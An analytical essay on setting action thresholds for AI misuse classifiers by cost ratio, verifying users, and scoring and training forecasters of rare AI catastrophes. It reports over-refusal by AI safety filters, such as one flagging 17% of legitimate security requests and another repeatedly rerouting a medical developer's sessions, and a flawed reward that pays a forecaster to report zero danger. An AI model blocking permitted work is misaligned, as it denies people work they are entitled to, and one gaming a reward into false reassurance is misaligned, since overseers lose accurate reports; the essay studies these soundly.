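False alarms affect some users much more than others. In the DeepMind study, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.5% of ordinary requests but 17% of legitimate security requests. Most people would rarely notice the filter, but it could block about one in six requests from a security professional.

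In 2026, a developer of medical AI software reported that Claude Fable 5's safety system had repeatedly moved legitimate sessions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The problem was reproducible, so retrying did not help. The developer had also encountered a false alarm while discussing AI honesty and classifier design. One account can't show how common such problems are, but it shows why counting blocked requests can understate the harm. Someone who loses 1% of their requests at random can usually rephrase them, but someone who loses every request on one subject can't use the product for that work.

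Constantin reported that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. Auditors can judge that decision by examining the requests it released. Suppose the old filter blocked 100 requests and the new one blocks 15 of them. Whether the change was justified depends on how many of the other 85 are harmful. At R = 1,000, releasing them lowers the expected loss if fewer than one in 1,001 is harmful. To establish that with 95% confidence, auditors would need to read about 3,000 released requests and find nothing harmful. The overall catch rate would be much less informative because it mixes the released requests with those the filter still blocks.

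### Different thresholds for verified users

A developer that checks who its users are and what they work on can require different amounts of evidence before flagging different users. The action threshold is still a probability of 1/(1 + R) for everyone with the same R. But the same request is less likely to be dangerous if it comes from a hospital's research team than from an anonymous account, so the detector needs stronger evidence to flag the team's request.

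At R = 10,000 and a base rate of one in 100,000, a detector should flag a request if its score is at least ten times as common among attacks as among harmless requests. If only one in ten million requests from verified users is harmful, the score would have to be at least 1,000 times as common. A false alarm may also do more harm when it affects these users, which lowers R and raises the required ratio further. But some of them have the skills and equipment to do more damage, which raises R.

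Suppose a service receives a million security requests, half of them from verified professionals. One in a million requests from professionals is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 from everyone else. A strict detector setting flags 10% of harmless requests and misses 5% of harmful ones, while a loose setting flags 0.5% and misses 40%.

| | Strict for all | Loose for all | Loose for verified users only |
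|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 99,950 | 4,998 | 52,450 |
| Expected harmful requests missed | 25.0 | 200.2 | 25.2 |
| Cost at R = 1,000 | 125,000 | 205,200 | 77,700 |

Using two settings removes almost half the false alarms and adds only 0.2 expected misses. The loose setting remains right for verified users as long as fewer than about one in 3,700 of their requests is harmful. That is 270 times the rate assumed here, so verification could be much worse than expected without changing the decision. The developer still has to measure the rate, because people who want to misuse the model have the most to gain from being verified.

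Verification would leave students and independent researchers under the strict setting if they have no institution to vouch for them, even though they may have legitimate reasons to ask the same questions. Checking people also has to be less of a burden than the false alarms it prevents, which number about 47,000 in this example.

### Holding back a model until its filters improve

A developer may conclude that no threshold is good enough for general release. According to Eadicicco, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

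The quality of the filters affects this choice. In the earlier example of watching, restricting or holding a model, restricting it prevented 700 units of harm, and holding it was better only above a 36% probability of danger. If the filters prevented only 400 units, that threshold would fall to 16%. If they prevented more than 860, restricting would be better than holding even if the danger were certain.

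Filters can also become inadequate even if their error rates stay the same. If a new model makes a successful attack twice as harmful, R doubles. The filters must then miss half as many attacks to keep the expected harm from misses the same, or the developer must accept more false alarms. Self-assessment might offset part of this, since more capable models catch more misuse. Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic's filters are good enough for general release only if the company publishes the error rates it requires and the kinds of traffic it will measure them on.

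## Scoring forecasts of rare AI catastrophes

A laboratory can measure a misuse detector's errors within weeks because the detector screens so many conversations. But AI has never killed a tenth of humanity, so forecasts of such a catastrophe can only be scored on years without one, and in those years the lowest forecast gets the best score.

### How many catastrophes a comparison takes

Take forecasters A and B from earlier, who report 0.1% and 1% for dangers with a true rate of 1%. Under the log score, each real danger costs A more than B by ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.303. Each quiet case costs B more than A by ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905. B's average lead per question is therefore

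0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.01407

Luck affects the result of a single question far more than that. The standard deviation of the lead is

(2.303 + 0.009) × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.230

After n independent questions, the average lead has a standard error of 0.230/√n. If we ask for a lead of two standard errors, a common minimum for ruling out luck, we need

n = (2 × 0.230/0.01407)² ≈ 1,070 questions

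| True rate | A reports | B reports | Questions needed | Real dangers expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1,070 | 10.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10,800 | 10.8 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 107,800 | 10.8 |

For rare dangers, the number of questions needed is about 10.8 divided by the true rate, so the comparison takes about 11 real dangers, however rare they are. Using a different score doesn't help much. At a true rate of 1%, the comparison takes about 1,960 questions under the Brier score and about 890 under the cost at R = 300. Smaller errors are harder to detect, and telling 0.5% from 1% under the log score takes about 5,100 questions.

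Exaggerated risk is much easier to detect than understated risk. If the true rate is 1%, a forecaster who always says 10% falls two standard errors behind B after about 45 questions, because the higher forecast scores worse every time no catastrophe occurs. A track record therefore reveals false alarms long before it reveals false reassurance, even though false reassurance is the more harmful error for anyone with a high cost ratio.

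The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Under the log score, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better. The number is that large mostly because the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If both answered the same questions, about 160,000 would be enough, and if those questions all concerned dangers with a probability below 1%, about 1,600 would be. The example still shows that a good record on everyday questions provides almost no information about skill at forecasting rare events.

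Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, since otherwise nobody would be left to collect a payout. A forecaster who cares about the payout therefore does best by reporting a probability of zero. This is another case of outcome weighting, with a weight of zero on extinction.

### Scoring forecasters on one another

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a substitute called *reciprocal scoring*. Organizers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams find out within days how well they did, even on questions about 2100.

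The method measures how well forecasters predict the other team's forecasts. It rewards honest forecasts of the danger only if a forecaster's best guess about the other team is also their best guess about the truth. This requires that the teams don't collude and have no easier way to predict each other's answers. Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which predictions of other people's forecasts were often as accurate as direct forecasts, but those experiments used questions whose answers researchers could check.

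A forecaster who believes a risk is 5% but expects the other team's median to be 0.5% should predict 0.5% to score well. If both teams do this, they will agree closely and receive excellent scores, even if their forecasts are falsely reassuring. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect "shared misconceptions".

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in a 2022 tournament whose 169 participants included AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares the fifth of each group who best predicted their peers' forecasts with the group as a whole.

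| Median forecast for 2100 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best peer predictors among them (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best peer predictors among them (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

Weighting forecasters by their peer scores would therefore lower the estimates, in one case by more than a factor of ten. That would be right if people who predict their peers well also predict the distant future well, but nobody has shown this. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters' answers, though they were no better at predicting the experts' answers. They may have been familiar with each other's views, since Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts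 with one another.

The method may also work less well each time organizers use it. AI as Normal Technology points out that the published medians from 2022 now give everyone an obvious number to predict. Later forecasts could converge on it without any new evidence.

### Questions that resolve sooner

Forecasters can instead answer short-run questions about events that would precede a catastrophe, and their answers can be scored against what happens. Karger and colleagues look for early indicators that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to each other, so that each adds information.

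The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from 2022 that resolved by mid-2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that over 18 months superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

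These errors show how a short-run score can reward shared false reassurance. Tournaments rank forecasters against each other, so if everyone underestimates the pace of AI progress, the winner is whoever underestimates it least. A forecaster can also score well by predicting AI progress perfectly and still be wrong about whether it leads to catastrophe, since the short-run questions never test that step.

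Using many indicators does not produce many independent questions, because one unexpectedly capable model can settle a dozen benchmark questions at once. If the score differences on every pair of questions have a correlation of just 0.1, even an unlimited number of questions provides no more information than 10 independent ones.

### Questions that would move the estimate

It helps to choose short-run questions by how much their answers would change the long-run forecast. Karger and colleagues arrange them in a *conditional tree*, which splits the future at each event and asks for the probability of catastrophe on each branch. They rate a question by its *Evidence Ratio*. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, this is

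difference between the branches' average forecasts / average spread of forecasts within a branch

A question scores close to zero if nobody's forecast of an AI catastrophe depends on the answer, as with whether the Red Sox win the World Series. The pace of AI progress is a much better question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert survey, the median probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 is 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Learning the pace of progress would therefore change the decision of anyone whose cost ratio is between 19 and 99.

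Agreement among forecasters raises the ratio whether or not it is justified. Suppose one question moves the average forecast from 1% to 2%, with a spread of 0.1 points, and another moves it from 1% to 10%, with a spread of 3 points. Their ratios are 10 and 3. A uniformly calm group would rank the first question higher and might never investigate the second, which could reveal a serious danger. The ratio also ignores how likely the event is, although Karger and colleagues say elsewhere that a good question must have a reasonable chance of a yes. By their reckoning, a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of extinction but is very unlikely, while naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would barely raise it. They advise teams to look for questions between these extremes.

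Scoring the answers is harder still, because only one branch comes true. If progress is rapid, nobody will learn whether the forecast for slow progress was right. Comparing the branches also doesn't measure a policy's effect. Governments may be more likely to restrict AI when it already looks dangerous, so catastrophe could be more common in worlds with restrictions even if the restrictions help. To avoid this problem, Karger and colleagues would ask how much the risk would fall if a policy took effect immediately. Applying a cost ratio requires that figure, but it concerns a world that nobody will observe, so they use reciprocal scoring instead.

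### Checks for consistency

Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent can reveal some errors before the outcome is known. For example, extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe that includes it, and a war within three years can't be less likely than a war within the first year.

Conditional forecasts allow subtler checks of consistency. Some of the 2022 forecasters also answered a survey after the tournament. Among the superforecasters who did, the median tournament forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. In the survey, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labor) arrives by 2070. A person who held both views could consistently give such AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070. The experts' medians were 2% and 6%, which would put the limit at 33%. Group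 medians can break this limit even when each person's forecasts respect it, and the wording of the two questions differed slightly, so organizers should run the check on each person's answers.

Consistency is a low bar, though. A forecaster who gives every catastrophe a probability of zero passes every test.

None of these methods covers dangers that nobody has thought to ask about. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters separately estimate their probability and cost. The US government already does part of this for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta. The approach should reveal some overlooked risks, but a scenario that no one writes still gets no probability, and underwriters who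 share an optimistic assumption will all underestimate the risk.

### What superforecasters and experts expect

The 2022 forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much disagreement between informed people matters. The superforecasters' median probabilities of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity were 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 0.35%, 5% and 12%. The table shows which group's forecast would justify an action with a given cost ratio.

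| R | Action threshold | Forecast for 2030 | Forecast for 2050 | Forecast for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Neither | Neither | Experts only |
| 30 | 3.2% | Neither | Experts only | Experts only |
| 100 | 0.99% | Neither | Experts only | Both |
| 1,000 | 0.0999% | Experts only | Both | Both |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | Both | Both | Both |

Superforecasters and experts disagree most about 2030, by a factor of 35, but that disagreement affects only decisions with R between about 285 and 10,000. Their disagreement about 2050 affects decisions with R between 19 and 136. In the earlier example of watching, restricting or holding an AI model, superforecasters would watch and experts would restrict if they acted on their 2050 forecasts. Both would restrict if they acted on their 2100 forecasts. Neither group's forecasts for any of the three dates would justify holding the model.

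The two groups also agreed more about spending than about risk. Both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, even though superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw AI as underfunded, so an extra dollar would do more good there.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gives separate figures for slow and rapid progress to 2030.

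| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also estimated the probability of a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Both expert groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. These forecasts are much easier to score than those of a global catastrophe. However, they can't settle whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, because the superforecasters of 2022 might accept that accidents will be frequent and still doubt that AI will kill so many people.

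### What one large revision proves

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its expectations had barely changed and that better models and evidence had made its forecasters "somewhat more confident". Even the group's most aggressive forecaster gave only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

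A large revision can come from an honest and well-calibrated forecaster. Such a forecaster can't expect to move in either direction on average, because any expected change should already be in the forecast. It follows that

chance of a probability ever rising from p to a higher level p′ ≤ p/p′

A forecast of 50% can therefore rise to 90% as much as 56% of the time, so one such rise is no evidence of a mistake. A forecast of 0.47% should reach 10% at most 4.7% of the time. If a forecaster put many separate risks near 0.5% and later raised them to 10%, that would be good evidence of earlier false reassurance, even before any catastrophe. The test can't detect false reassurance from forecasters who refuse to revise their forecasts.

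The direction of successive revisions also provides some evidence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later raised to 75%. The group then moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. The first revision came in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row toward earlier dates would happen one time in eight. This is enough reason to watch for a lag in the forecasts, but much too little evidence to establish that there is one.

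The new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, other assumptions give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says it is guessing when it attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI. The public version of the report also omits the detailed evidence that growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Because the forecasters all responded to the same estimate, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

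The revision by itself is also weak evidence about catastrophe. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, raising the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 60% would raise the risk of catastrophe by 2030 from 0.31% to 0.63%, based on the 2026 panel's figures. That would change the decision at R = 200, but the 2022 disagreement about the risk by 2030 was far larger.

### How good AI forecasters are

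On ordinary questions, AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. The institute concedes that its adjustment for their age becomes less reliable over time.

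The benchmark also gives forecasters the current market price for the half of its questions taken from prediction markets, so they can do well on those questions by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 human and AI entries clearly beat the price.

A direct contest between humans and bots avoids the outdated baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points, so the gap has shrunk, but it is unclear who is ahead. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another competition, the summer Metaculus Cup,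 in August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that AI agents could not compete with the best humans.

These comparisons do not test forecasts of rare catastrophes. ForecastBench takes its questions from economic, financial and conflict data, Wikipedia and prediction markets. Systems could match superforecasters on all these questions and still be wrong by a factor of ten about dangers with probabilities below 1%. The results therefore give little reason to trust the probabilities of catastrophe that leading models gave, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050.

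Forecasting also shows signs of weakness in areas closer to AI risk. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If AI forecasters learn from human forecasts, the two may agree because they share a mistake.

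### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI-caused extinction. A forecaster can justify a number with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Forecasts of extinction by AI have neither, so they regard the figures as guesses that seem more authoritative than they are because they look precise. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

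A probability given on its own should not carry much weight, and people misread such numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. At that probability, a precaution is worth taking if false reassurance would do more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm.

Their claim that scoring inflates the estimates is less convincing. They argue that unsure forecasters will choose the high end of their range to avoid the log score's unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens. But the best report is the average of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and the average is also the right number to use for a decision. If it looks inflated beside a typical guess, that is only because the worst possibilities account for most of the risk.

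Policymakers who drop numerical forecasts still have to judge how likely the outcomes are. AI as Normal Technology recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and rejects restrictions on AI development as likely to increase the danger. Both positions depend on such judgments. A government that declines to restrict AI is also acting on a controversial belief that the people who would bear the risk can reasonably reject. Stating a probability at least lets others see how much worse false reassurance would have to be than a false alarm for the conclusion to change. Karger and colleagues would keep the forecasts unbiased and let policymakers give the worse error more weight afterward, which seems the best arrangement. Where forecasts differ by a factor of ten or more, governments should start with actions that make sense across the whole range.

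Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting two numbers alongside the probability to show how much evidence supports it. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. For example, a die might have a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. A reasonable probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

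Two experts can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons.

| | Well-informed expert | Poorly informed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophe (Belief) | 25% | 0.1% |
| Evidence against | 75% | 0.3% |
| Ignorance | 0% | 99.6% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |

In Lohn's method, the probability of catastrophe is the evidence for it divided by the total evidence for and against it. If new research moved one percentage point from ignorance to evidence against catastrophe, the poorly informed expert's probability would fall from 25% to about 7%. Before taking an expensive or irreversible step, policymakers would want to know how much a little research could change the estimate.

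Neither Belief nor Plausibility can replace the probability in a decision. At R = 100, the poorly informed expert's Belief is below the action threshold and the Plausibility is far above it. Acting on Belief would treat ignorance as safety and produce false reassurance about any new danger, while acting on Plausibility would justify precautions against almost anything nobody has studied.

Combining experts' judgments adds another difficulty. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign it to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule for combining them. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. His practical recommendation does not depend on the rules, because policymakers only need to ask experts how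 strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

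## Training AI forecasters and classifiers for unequal costs

Developers who train a model to estimate danger can account for the cost ratio, R, in three ways. They can change the training data, usually by *oversampling*, which means repeating dangerous cases until they are no longer rare. They can change the *loss*, the penalty that training is designed to reduce, to make it larger for missed dangers. Or they can train an ordinary model and use R only to set the threshold for acting on its output. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) groups methods for handling unequal costs in much the same way.

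### Oversampling, and how to undo it

Oversampling exaggerates danger by a known amount. A trained model's odds that a case is dangerous depend on how common dangers were in its training data and on how strongly the details of the case point to danger. Repeating every dangerous case w times multiplies the first factor by w and leaves the second alone. Dividing the model's odds by w therefore restores honest probabilities:

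q = p/(p + w(1 − p))

Here p is the model's output and q is the corrected probability. The same formula recovers a forecaster's belief from a report that outcome weighting has inflated. If dangers make up a share b of real cases and a share m of the training data, then

w = [m/(1 − m)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a developer balances the training data so that half the cases in it are dangerous. This multiplies the odds of danger by w = 999, so an output of 50% means an actual risk of 0.1%, and even an output of 99% means a risk of only 9%.

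As with outcome weighting, flagging every case with an uncorrected output above 50% means acting as if R equaled w, which suits a user with R = 999 only if w is also 999. If only one real case in 100,000 is dangerous, balancing the data makes w 99,999, and the same cutoff flags any case with more than a one-in-100,000 chance of being dangerous. Correcting the output also requires the base rate in actual use, which is hard to know for misuse. A tenfold error in the base rate causes a tenfold error in the corrected odds.

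*Undersampling*, which discards harmless cases, changes the odds in the same way and can be corrected in the same way, but it wastes data. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested it on five datasets. On the most unbalanced dataset, with a ratio of 70 to 1, undersampling raised the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.8 to 39.5 percentage points. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training sets that undersampling leaves. But the analytic correction repairs the probabilities, which suggests that the altered base rate caused much of the error.

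A popular alternative, SMOTE, invents new cases. It picks a dangerous case, finds one of its nearest dangerous neighbors and places a new case at a random point on the line between them. The formula above no longer works, because the invented cases change what a typical danger looks like as well as how common dangers are. Developers have to recalibrate the model on untouched data by fitting a curve that converts its scores into observed frequencies. In Liu's tests, recalibration cut the calibration error by up to 66% and barely affected ranking. But recalibrating for rare dangers takes a lot of labeled data. At a true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 cases contain only about ten dangers, so the measured rate could easily be off by half.

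The evidence for SMOTE and its variants is weaker than their popularity suggests. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) found that new variants beat the original in 79% of the comparisons their inventors published, excluding ties. Independent studies found that the gains shrink when the model is strong and its threshold is tuned. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications generate synthetic cases before splitting the data into training and test sets. A synthetic training case can then be nearly identical to a test case, which makes the model look better than it is.

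The survey covers tables of data, not text, so its conclusions may not fully apply to misuse detectors. In medicine, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* compared oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE in logistic regression, a simple statistical model. All three made the model strongly overestimate risks, and none ranked patients better than an uncorrected model. Moving the threshold instead gave a similar balance between misses and false alarms.

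Oversampling may still help the training process. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous and the model learns from batches of 32 cases, 97% of the batches contain no dangerous cases. Oversampling makes dangerous cases appear more regularly, and the developer can correct the model's probabilities afterward.

### Putting the costs in the loss

Multiplying the loss on dangerous cases by w inflates a model's probabilities just as repeating those cases w times does, and the same formula corrects them. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that training with a user's unequal costs did not give that user the best model in two tasks, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and classifying images in a standard benchmark. For pneumonia, they trained one model with weights of 99 to 1 and another with no weights, then adjusted the second model's predictions to reflect the same costs.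 The second model had a lower weighted loss at every stage of training in all five runs.

Autor and colleagues explain that the loss affects what a model learns as well as what it reports. Weights that produce the right reports can weaken the incentive to learn. The threshold weight shows how this could happen. After correction, a log loss that multiplies dangerous cases by w has the threshold weight

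w / [c(1 − c)(1 + (w − 1)c)]

With w = 99, thresholds from 0.1% to 1% count about 13 times as much as those from 10% to 90%, compared with about half as much without the weighting. The weighted model therefore gains relatively little from learning to tell a 10% case from a 90% case, and it may need to learn such obvious distinctions before it can make finer ones. Two tasks are too few to show that weighting always backfires, but they are enough reason for developers to compare weighted and unweighted models before relying on the weighting.

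### When changing only the threshold is enough

A flexible model with ample data can learn accurate probabilities at every level of risk, so each user can apply their own R afterward, and change it, without retraining the model. But *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold does not guarantee error rates when the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

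A tailored loss can help when the model is too small, or has too little data, to learn everything. Suppose a model can learn only one of two distinctions, and its user has R = 300, which gives an action threshold of 0.33%.

| | Among 1,000 suspicious requests | Among 100,000 ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| True risks | 20% for half, 80% for half | 0.5% for a fifth, 0.01% for the rest |
| Fall in total Brier penalty | 90 | 0.4 |
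| Fall in total log penalty | 193 | 134 |
| Saving at R = 300, in false alarms | 0 | 10,100 |

Under either score, the model improves more by learning to sort the suspicious requests, but that doesn't help this user, who should flag all of them anyway. A proper score that concentrates its weight near 0.33% would push the model toward the useful distinction. The modified XGBoost model in the breast cancer comparison by Flores and colleagues gained from such a focus.

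Recalibration can't fix a model that has learned the wrong distinction. A model that can't sort the ordinary requests by risk may give them all a probability of 0.108%, their true average, and still be perfectly calibrated. The loss to users when cases with different risks share one score is called *grouping loss*. More data or a larger model might remove the need to choose between the two distinctions, and would also help users with other cost ratios.

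### One forecaster, five proper rewards

If the outcomes are known and the model outputs a probability directly, developers can use a proper score as the loss. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that this leads to the same best answer as reinforcement learning but avoids its random variation. Reinforcement learning is more useful for a forecaster that reasons in text before it answers. The model writes several answers to each question, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards for that group more likely.

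In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which proper score serves as the reward. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a language model with about 120 billion parameters, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions and kept another 965 for testing, all based on news from July 2024 to January 2026. For each question, the model saw only news from before a cutoff date and forecast an event 7 to 90 days ahead. About 28% of the events happened.

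Turtel and colleagues trained five versions with the same settings but different rewards: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score (another common proper score) and two scores from the beta family. They describe Beta(2,8) as emphasizing low probabilities and Beta(8,8) as emphasizing those near 50%. They then had each version answer every test question five times.

| Reward | Brier score | Log penalty | Calibration error (percentage points) | AUC |
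|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 11.0 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 4.3 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 5.7 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 5.4 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 4.5 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 9.5 | 0.737 |

Training with each of the five rewards improved the Brier score significantly. Apart from the Beta(8,8) model, the trained models differed much less from one another than from the original model. Training on a score did not reliably produce the best result on that score. The Beta(2,8) model came third on the Beta(2,8) score, behind the log and Brier models, and the Beta(8,8) model came last of the five on the Beta(8,8) score. This ranking is not robust, though, because the Beta(2,8) model came first on its own score when one answer per question was used instead of five.

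Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each version's improvement came from changes in bias, noise and information. *Bias* means forecasting too high or too low on average. *Noise* is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to what happens, and *information* is variation that is related to it. The next table gives each contribution as a percentage of the original model's estimated Brier score.

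| Reward | From less bias | From less noise | From more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

The log and Brier models improved by almost the same total amount, but the log model's forecasts were more consistent and the Brier model's contained more information. Consistency matters to someone who acts on a single answer. A user of the Brier model can reduce the noise by asking several times and taking the median. With five answers, this lowered its Brier score to 0.161, slightly better than the log model's 0.163.

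The main weakness is that each of the five versions was trained only once, with one random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three seeds each. On average, the log model then had the slightly better Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, which reverses the order in the main test, and the two had the same AUC. The contrast between low noise and more information remained. They did not repeat the training for the other three rewards. They also did not tune the settings for each reward, and some versions wrote answers about seven times as long as others, so the versions used unequal amounts of computing power.

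### Why the experiment says little about severe risks

Before calculating rewards, Turtel and colleagues clipped forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which prevents infinite penalties. But at R = 1,000 the action threshold is 0.0999%, just below the clipping floor. A user should act on a forecast of 0.1% but not on one of 0.01%, yet both earn the same reward. Training therefore didn't reward the model for distinguishing probabilities just above the threshold from those below it.

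Even without the floor, Beta(2,8) would not be a good reward for such users, because it puts only about 0.004% of its weight on thresholds below 0.1%, compared with 0.1% for the Brier score. It gives more weight than the Brier score only to thresholds between about 1.5% and 38%, or cost ratios of about 2 to 64. The table shows where each reward puts its weight after clipping.

| Reward | Thresholds of 0.1% to 1% (R from 99 to 999) | Thresholds of 1% to 10% (R from 9 to 99) |
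|---|---|---|
| Log | 17% | 17% |
| Brier | 0.9% | 9% |
| Spherical | 0.5% | 5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.3% | 22% |
| Beta(8,8) | almost none | 0.003% |

Only the log reward gives much weight to cost ratios in the hundreds. The published results do not report rare events separately, so it is unknown whether this weighting made the log model better at forecasting them. The test was probably too small to show an improvement anyway, because distinguishing a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1% takes about 1,070 questions when the true rate is 1%, and the test had fewer.

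A poorly designed floor can reward forecasters for reporting no danger. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a log reward whose penalty stops growing once the probability given to the actual outcome falls below 0.1%. When no danger appears, a lower report still gets a better reward. The paper proves that this reward is not proper, because a forecaster who thinks a danger is less likely than 0.1% does best to report zero. Comparing the expected penalties shows that reporting zero also beats an honest report for higher beliefs, up to about 0.27%. At R = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of danger is high enough that the user should act, but a forecaster who believes that figure would get a higher expected reward by reporting zero.

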